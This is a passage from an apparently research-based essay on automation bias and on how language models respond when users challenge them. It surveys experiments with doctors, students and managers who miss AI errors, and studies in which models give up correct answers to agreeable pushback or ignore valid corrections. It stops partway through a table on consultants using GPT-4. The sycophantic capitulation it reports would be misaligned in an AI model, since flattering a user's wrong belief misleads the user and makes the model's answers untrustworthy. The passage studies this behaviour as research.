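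Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for students without it, because it helped them catch more of the events it reported correctly.

The students apparently relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. One explanation is that people busy with a joystick stop looking at the gauges once an aid usually reports what they show. Skitka did not vary the workload, however, so the experiment cannot show how much workload contributed.

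### Effort, track record and fluency

People check more when a right answer is worth more to them. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave participants hard mazes and an AI's answer to each. Participants earned 1 cent for a correct answer on some mazes and 50 cents on others, and they over-relied on the AI less on the 50-cent mazes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users also defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

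Users gain less from checking a chatbot that has a good track record. If it is wrong once in five answers, a user who checks everything will find an error about every five checks. If it is wrong once in a hundred, finding an error will take about a hundred checks, and the user may reasonably stop looking. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested AI advice with 101 generalist doctors, notes that high accuracy can therefore make errors more likely to pass undetected. Giving up on checks is less sensible when the chatbot is suggesting a drug dose than when it is suggesting a film.

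Users may also miss errors because the AI writes fluently. A person who is guessing often hesitates, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Doctors given faulty advice

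Researchers can measure how many of an AI's errors doctors miss by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms using what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written its suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

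| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so experience helped mainly when they were wrong. With incorrect suggestions, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The experiment does not predict error rates in a clinic, where an AI would probably not start with perfect suggestions and then be wrong in 30% of cases.

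Trials with language models have since found smaller but still substantial losses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

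Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages probably understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had a sound one. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some in the second group may never have seen the errors.

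The course clearly did not make the doctors immune. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Doctors can also miss an error after looking at the evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of the 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant any errors, because the model behind CORA already made enough.

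With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where at least one source seemed to support it.

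A source can therefore make it harder to spot the error it should expose. But the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether the sources looked convincing. Doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously, and so seen support in them partly because they had changed their minds.

Explanations have a similar drawback. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI's advice. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. On those figures, explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time (4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6) ≈ 0.52). Almost any AI worth using is right more often than that, so a hospital could add explanations, see accuracy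 improve, and not notice that its doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Other trials have found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined cases with and without an AI's help. Their accuracy fell after they saw its advice in 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they had adopted a wrong answer. These percentages are low partly because they include observations where the AI was right. In the CORA study, doctors abandoned a right answer in 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The rate across all decisions is what a hospital needs when deciding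 whether to buy an AI, but researchers measuring user oversight need the rate among cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that researchers could do little better than chance at telling which notes from real consultations were written by doctors who had a chatbot's assistance. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison was not designed to show whether they adopted its occasional errors.

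### Preferring not to know

Some people avoid looking into an AI's reasoning because they may not like what they find. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to act as loan officers for a private US lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. There were 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). For each pair of unemployed borrowers, an AI predicted that one had less than a 10% chance of defaulting and the other more than 90%. Participants could choose whether to see the prediction and, in many conditions, whether to see an explanation that might reveal that the borrower's race or gender had affected it.

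In the loan experiment described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the paper, also titled *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the increase in avoidance of explanations at 8.8 percentage points, or about a fifth.

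Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Loan officers who learn that the AI penalises women have to choose between the bonus and a clear conscience, but they can keep both if they don't look. Participants who saw that the AI had penalised women or people who weren't white were more likely to override it. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared, so a general dislike of reading explanations is unlikely to have caused the difference.

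These participants were avoiding moral discomfort, which would remain however politely an AI answered their questions. They avoided examining the recommendation that maximised profit, and anyone who overrode it was rejecting how it treated borrowers rather than correcting a forecast, so they were not exactly missing errors in the AI's predictions. The bonus explains only part of the avoidance, since many people skipped the explanation even when they had no money at stake in the loan.

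Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also undervalue explanations by mistake. An AI had labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate, which is no sign of risk. This made the explanation more useful, because participants who learned that the gap had caused the label would now know to distrust the label. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan led them through the reasoning.

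Chatbot users may make the same mistake when they know something the chatbot doesn't. Suppose a patient knows that a past abnormal test result was a laboratory mix-up. The patient has a particularly good reason to ask whether the chatbot's warning depends on that result, but may conclude that there is no need to ask.

### Answering to someone for the decision

Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they felt the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. This correlation suggests that people might check more if they had to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea with a similar flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable.

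Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that making pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to do all three. An experimenter's reminder may add little because pilots expect to answer for their mistakes anyway.

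Adding a second person does not by itself reduce errors. In another experiment by Skitka, 144 students flew either alone or with a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of omission and commission as the students flying alone. Sharing the job with a colleague may reduce each person's sense of responsibility.

Treating an AI as a colleague might have a similar effect. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles and colleagues asked managers to review five documents containing errors. They told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, a human team member called Alex, or an AI team member called Alex-3. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. Individual accountability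 for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the share attributed to the AI rose by 8.

In Krass's more cautious account, the differences across all the managers were mostly not statistically significant. They were large only among managers whose companies already had "AI employees". These managers monitored Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's, but their companies may differ from others in many ways. One manager told the researchers that when an AI agent called Kevin gets something wrong, people at the company ask why Kevin made the mistake.

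Having to answer to someone can also make users worse at overseeing AI, depending on what that person wants. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a 2025 experiment in which managers gave smaller bonuses to people who departed from an AI's advice, even when those people had thought harder and reached a better result. An employee with such a manager has a reason to follow advice that looks wrong. Almog's participants, by contrast, rejected good AI advice because they worried about how following it would look.

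In the earlier example, a person who thought an AI had a 4% chance of being wrong stayed silent because the expected benefit of objecting was only 4 and the effort was 5. Suppose the person will also have to explain any mistake to a colleague, and avoiding that embarrassment adds 50 to the benefit of 100 from catching an error. The expected benefit rises to 6, so objecting becomes worthwhile. If a manager instead punishes departures from the AI's advice, and that penalty adds 10 to the social cost, the expected benefit would have to exceed 15.

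Removing every social pressure could reduce oversight. Fear of offending an advisor discourages people from objecting, but expecting to justify a decision to someone else encourages them to check it. A person who consults a chatbot alone faces neither pressure. It would be better if users felt comfortable contradicting the advisor but knew that a colleague would later ask why they had agreed with it.

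### Looking for errors on request

A user who is willing to check still has to find the mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for errors in GPT-5's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant saw one problem solved in six formats, some with an error and some without. For each solution, they marked one step as wrong, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

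| Format of the reasoning | Found the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

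Plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results on both measures, but slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Participants missed more than two in five errors with that format. They most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems. They found most of the errors in that format, but they also saw more errors that weren't there than in any other. People may therefore choose a format because it makes them feel thorough, even when another would make them more accurate.

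These were favourable conditions for finding errors. The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, the solutions averaged about four steps, and anyone who was unsure could compare the six versions of the same problem. A person reading a long report from a chatbot has none of these advantages. Being asked to look for mistakes may also have made participants more suspicious and so increased false alarms. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements, and the exact ranking of the formats could change in a larger study.

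False alarms matter more when the AI is usually right. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a user reviews them all as accurately as participants did when shown a plan followed by a solution. The user would find about 6 of the 10 errors (0.571 × 10) and object to about 17 of the 90 correct answers (0.192 × 90), so roughly three in four objections would be mistaken. With step-by-step reasoning, the user would find 9 or 10 errors and object to about 7 correct answers, so roughly two in five objections would be mistaken. The harm from mistaken objections depends on whether the AI defends its correct answers or abandons them.

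## Does a challenged AI correct its errors or just agree?

The effect of challenges on accuracy depends on how the AI responds and which answers the user challenges, and one formula covers both.

Let *a* be the share of answers that the AI gets right at first. Users challenge a share q_w of its wrong answers and a share q_r of its right ones. A challenge to a wrong answer leads to a warranted correction with probability *r*, and a challenge to a right answer leads to an unwarranted reversal with probability *b*. If users always adopt the AI's final answer, their accuracy after the challenges is

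A′ = a + (1 − a)·q_w·r − a·q_r·b

The middle term adds the errors that challenges correct, and the last term subtracts the right answers that they overturn. Accuracy rises only if

q_w / q_r > a·b / ((1 − a)·r)

The left side measures how selectively users challenge. The right side is the ratio they need to exceed with a particular AI. If the right side is 3, users must challenge wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones to gain anything.

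### A worked example

In an October 2026 experiment, Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions. It answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then tried several follow-up messages, each on all 200 conversations.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
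| The correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| A wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The bare challenge corrected 15% of the wrong answers and overturned 60% of the right ones, so challenging every answer cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. To break even, a user would have to challenge wrong answers at about 5.9 times (71/12) the rate at which they challenged right ones. Even a fairly discerning user who challenged half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones would end up slightly less accurate, at about 59%.

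Few users may be that selective. In the error-spotting experiment by Lim, Shin and Hong, the ratio was about 3 when participants read a plan followed by a solution, and about 12 when they read plain step-by-step reasoning. Those participants checked different problems from a different model, but the comparison suggests that a bare challenge could help or harm depending on how easily the user can follow the AI's reasoning.

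The required ratio is lower when the user objects by proposing a specific answer. If the AI's answer is right, any different answer the user proposes is wrong, and proposing a wrong answer overturned 77 right answers. If every objection to a wrong answer names the right one, the objections correct 57 wrong answers, and the required ratio falls to 77/57, or about 1.35. The user who challenges half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones would now reach about 70%.

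However, people who correctly suspect an error often don't know the right answer. If half of their objections to wrong answers propose another wrong answer, the required ratio rises to about 2.7. Specific objections still work better than bare ones as long as about one in five or more names the right answer. The AI's response matters most to users who have only a hunch, because those who are certain can ignore it.

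Phrasing the objection politely made little difference. Across the 200 questions, saying "I think it's" followed by the right answer changed about 30% of answers from wrong to right, while saying "I think you might be off" changed fewer than 5%.

All these ratios are calculated from Tran's counts for one small model that gave short answers to trivia questions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in two other small models, which abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

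### Bare challenges to stronger models

*Certainty robustness* tested four larger models with two bare challenges on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. It counted corrections and reversals separately, so the required ratio can be calculated for each model.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": corrected / lost | Required ratio | "You are wrong!": corrected / lost | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
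| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 0.3 | 11 / 14 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 0.9 | 11 / 93 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 12.0 | 11 / 30 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 0.5 | 18 / 14 | 0.8 |

A ratio below 1 means that even challenging every answer improves accuracy. Asking Gemini 3 Pro "Are you sure?" was therefore fairly safe, but the same question made GPT-5.2 abandon more than half of its right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coped with the question but abandoned 71% of its right answers when told that it was wrong. Some of these ratios are based on very few changes (nine for Gemini), and all four models date from 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones. But they show that a more capable model is not necessarily more stable, and that a model can handle one form of doubt well and another badly.

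Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found something similar on a much larger scale, testing eleven frontier models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. They compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's challenge. The models that gave way most to a bare challenge were generally not those that did so most when a user asserted the opposite answer. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any reasoning.

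Many tests leave models little room to work through a problem again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited some of the models' replies to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, and others to 1,024. Under the longer limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers, up from 12%, and abandoned 14% of its right ones, up from 8%.

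Because the model was right about two-thirds of the time at first, the short replies lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and the long replies raised it by 5.7. The required ratio fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. The accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B fell by 2.6 points with short replies and rose by 3.8 with long ones. Guessing cannot explain all the corrections, since switching every wrong answer to one of the other three options at random would correct only a third of them.

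The same challenge did not clearly help OLMo-2 7B, another small model. On one set of science questions, its accuracy fell by 1.2 points even with long replies, although this could be chance. It got 77% of these questions right at first, so it had many right answers to lose. It opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but changed far fewer of its right answers. Someone who reads only the concession could wrongly conclude that the model has changed its answer.

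Long replies probably help less when the model lacks a fact. A model can redo a calculation, but if it doesn't know who wrote a book, thinking longer may not help. Tran's trivia questions mostly depend on knowing facts, which may partly explain why expressing doubt alone led to so few corrections.

### Saying what is wrong

A user can often say something useful about an error without knowing the right answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested feedback at three levels of detail. They had a model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, a database command that deleted inactive accounts became one that deleted every account. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to improve the answers.

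| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detailed feedback helped both Gemini and Qwen correct errors. Gemini left 13.7% of the errors in place without feedback. Telling it that there was an error removed about a quarter of these, saying what the error was removed nearly half, and explaining how to fix it removed about two-thirds. In real conversations, feedback from users raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. The results from real conversations are less reliable because an AI judged whether each problem was fixed, and it often disagreed with human annotators on these conversations.

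Gemini's 86% without any feedback differs greatly from the result of Tran's experiment, in which asking again corrected nothing. The main reason may be the source of the errors. A model can often spot an error that someone has planted in a good answer, because the error conflicts with what the model would have written, but it is less likely to spot one caused by its own missing or mistaken knowledge.

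Every initial answer in this experiment was wrong, so the experiment could not show whether the AI would abandon a correct answer when challenged. Detailed feedback from a mistaken user may be just as effective at making a correct answer worse.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments for wrong options after the models had answered correctly. Language models wrote the arguments, and the prompt introduced them neutrally rather than as a user's disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and the steadiest model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5%. Longer arguments swayed two of the smaller Qwen models more often but made no clear difference to GPT-5.1. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and leaving it on might have made them steadier.

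A very accurate model has many right answers that users could talk it out of. GPT-5.1 answered at least 89% of these questions correctly. Even if a good argument always corrected its wrong answers, users who argued this well for wrong options would need to object to its wrong answers at nearly twice the rate they objected to its right ones to keep its accuracy from falling (0.89 × 0.234 / 0.11 ≈ 1.9).

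Criticising the reasoning may be safer than arguing for another answer. In a test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none after a critique of its reasoning that did not say whether the answer was wrong, but it abandoned right answers again when also told that it had been wrong. Twenty cases are weak evidence, but a model with sound reasoning would plausibly have less to change when someone examines that reasoning.

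### The same argument, side by side

Language models often judge competing answers fairly well when they see them together, yet accept poor arguments from users. Kim and Khashabi (2025) investigated this difference in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed, and chose cases so that the tested model was right about half the time and the conflicting answer was right the rest of the time.

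In the conversation condition, the tested model received the conflicting answer and its reasoning as the user's next message. In the side-by-side condition, the same model received the question and both answers in a single message and was asked to choose the more accurate one. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong answer over its own right one in 23.5% of conversations and 13.4% of side-by-side comparisons. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 49.6% and 25.7%. GPT-4o mini was the only one of the eight models that made this error less often in conversation.

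The table shows averages across the eight models. The last column uses the accuracy formula to give the initial accuracy above which a user who challenges every answer would end up with less accurate answers.

| How the other answer was presented | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Formal rebuttal, with reasoning | 45% | 66% | 60% |
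| Formal rebuttal, answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% | 55% |

How often the models changed their answers varied widely, but their ability to tell good rebuttals from bad ones varied only slightly between conditions. If a model is right 80% of the time, challenging every answer would lower its average accuracy in all five conditions. Models changed their answers most often when told "The answer should be C," with no reason given, and they were also worst at telling whether that rebuttal was right. Doctors in the antidepressant trial were similarly bad at distinguishing two medical conditions when a patient asked for a drug by name.

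A rebuttal may be more persuasive in conversation because a user's reply shows which answer the user wants, as well as giving a reason to reconsider. If the user insists on C, the model can easily satisfy them by choosing C. In a side-by-side comparison, nobody has expressed a preference, so the model has only the two answers to go on. "The answer should be C" persuaded the models far more often than a formal rebuttal that gave the same answer with no reasoning, which supports this explanation.

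But models can be less likely to correct an error when the evidence against it is presented as the user's opinion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four models evidence against their wrong answers, either as "a reference note" or as something the user thought. All four corrected fewer errors when the same evidence was presented as the user's opinion. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 61% of its errors after the note and 54% after the opinion. Users may therefore do better to paste in a source than to paraphrase it as their own view.

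The order of the messages may also matter. In conversation, the rebuttal arrives after the model has committed to an answer, while the judge sees both answers at once. Kim and Khashabi changed the order, the apparent source and the question put to the model simultaneously, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They also found that models were more likely to accept rebuttals with better reasoning, which suggests that the quality of an argument still has some influence in conversation.

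They recommend that users who want to correct a model start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. This should help on average, but side-by-side judgement also has weaknesses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare revisions of the same faulty answer. When Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected version just 55% of the time. It seemed to favour improvements in style, and it often missed the errors that Flash had been unable to find alone.

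### Pushback on personal advice

Many disagreements with chatbots are about questions that have no verifiable answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for advice on health, work, relationships and other personal matters. An automated classifier labelled Claude's behaviour sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

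The classifier flagged 9% of the conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other areas. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others added a lot of detail from their side of the story.

Pushback may have caused some of the extra sycophancy, but the comparison can't show how much. People probably push back more in emotional or one-sided disputes, where Claude might be too agreeable anyway. The classifier also checked whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, a test it could fail only if someone challenged it. Some pushback gives Claude a good reason to revise its advice, as when a user adds that a partner has apologised.

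Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships for training newer models. Another copy of Claude graded the new models' replies against Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should behave. The company then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and both it and Claude Mythos Preview improved in other areas too.

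In one test, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That is a good answer because it responds to the objection without simply giving in.

The test was demanding, since each model had to continue from sycophantic replies as if it had written them. But Anthropic changed many things between versions and doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Its published results also don't show how often the new models accepted justified pushback, so some of the improvement could reflect a general reluctance to accept any pushback.

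Models may give way for different reasons in personal and factual conversations. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of the user's personality and background. On factual questions, these details did not systematically make the models more likely to give way, and the challenge itself had a larger effect. But in simulated ten-round debates, one model abandoned its position more often when the rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience. A personal story may be harder to dismiss than a bare claim, whether or not it is better evidence.

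### Where the tendency comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good replies. In preference training, developers reward the kinds of replies people prefer, often using a second model to predict those preferences.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to an accurate one, the reward model learns this preference, and training then strengthens it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism theoretically but acknowledges that most earlier evidence is observational. Comparing finished chatbots cannot show which training stage made them sycophantic.

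Yang, Zehr and colleagues (November 2026) dispute this account in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using the copies that developers had released from each stage of training. After instruction tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

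In one test, researchers directly measured unwarranted reversals by challenging right answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, from simply disagreeing to citing a source.

| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
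| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

On this test, preference training made two of the three models slightly less likely to change their answers. The highest rates came straight after pre-training, but these are hard to interpret because a model that has not learned to hold a conversation may change its answer erratically rather than out of deference. SmolLM3 had an extra training stage between pre-training and instruction tuning. Its rate was only 24.5% after that stage, and instruction tuning then more than doubled it.

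Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about pre-training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 copies of models from five families. After pre-training alone, models rarely dropped an answer in response to an objection, but every copy that had been through later training showed this behaviour. The two papers used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. On either account, models learn much of the behaviour before preference training begins, so developers who adjust only preference training will probably miss part of the cause.

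Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. Typical examples from instruction tuning and preference training scored about the same, but instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from instruction tuning.

Human preferences may still partly explain the sycophancy. In all three model families, the replies that preference training rewarded scored higher for sycophancy than the ones it discouraged. Much of the instruction-tuning data also came from larger chatbots that had already been through preference training, so the smaller models may have learned to please people by copying those chatbots. The study cannot trace that influence, and its findings may not apply to much larger models.

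### Models that refuse valid corrections

A test that counted only unwarranted reversals would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answer, even when a user had found a real mistake. Models already keep most of their wrong answers when asked only "Are you sure?" Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 of its 31 wrong answers and GPT-5.2 corrected 6 of its 67. GPT-5.2 also readily gave up correct answers, so both faults can occur in the same model.

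Repeating a question does little to correct an AI's errors. Tran repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B about 81 trivia questions that it had got wrong twice, and by the tenth turn it had corrected three. It corrected none when asked in a new conversation, and between 75% and 95% when told the right answer, depending on the wording.

Tran also gave four models a single sentence from a document related to the question. The best-matching sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of these persistent errors, while the best-matching one without it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also led the models to abandon between 22% and 70% of their correct answers. A user who pastes in a vaguely relevant source may therefore make the model's answers worse.

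Making a model less stubborn often makes it more sycophantic, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues trained four small models to keep right answers when a user pressed them to accept a wrong one. Three of the models then gave up right answers less often on all four sets of questions. But in nine of those twelve combinations of model and question set, the model became less likely to correct a wrong answer when given good evidence. The worst result came from Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking questions, where unwarranted reversals fell by 33 percentage points but corrections after a reference note fell by 54.

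Training the same model to accept evidence had the opposite drawback, raising corrections on mathematical problems by 15 points but also raising unwarranted reversals by 12. Training for both goals at once worked better, but it did not improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, was the hardest to sway before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more.

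Simple instructions not to be sycophantic seem to involve a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a reliable outside source. Models that deferred less to users also deferred less to the reliable source. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced deference to both, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

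A model's confidence in its answer is of limited use in deciding when it should yield. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named a different answer, most trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability, even when it had room for a long reply.

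Lee also tried to prevent reversals by altering the model's internal activity as it answered. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without any reasoning, this cut unwarranted reversals from 6% to zero, but it also cut warranted corrections from 14% to 1.5%. In short replies, the internal signals that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped to predict whether it would abandon a right one, but in long replies they did not. This suggests that developers might be able to reduce reversals without losing corrections when a model can reason before answering, although Lee did not test the intervention on Qwen3-4B with full-length replies.

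## Do users who argue with an AI make better decisions?

Break-even ratios like those for Tran's small model leave out users who reject the AI's final answer and users whom the AI talks out of a correct doubt.

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer and the user has doubts. Without asking anything, the user would reject the answer with probability *d*. If the user challenges it, the AI corrects itself with probability *r*. Otherwise the AI defends its answer, and its defence wins over a share *s* of the users who would have rejected it. Challenging then keeps the error out with probability

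r + (1 − r)·d·(1 − s)

If *r* is 0.15, about the rate at which Tran's model corrected wrong answers when told "I think that's wrong", and *d* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5 (both invented values), a user who challenges the AI avoids the error about 41% of the time, compared with 60% for a user who trusts the doubt and asks nothing. With these values of *d* and *s*, challenging helps only if the AI corrects more than about 43% of its errors when challenged.

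### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, describe a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 373 had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The designers wanted a case that consultants would do well on and that GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of guidance.

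| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
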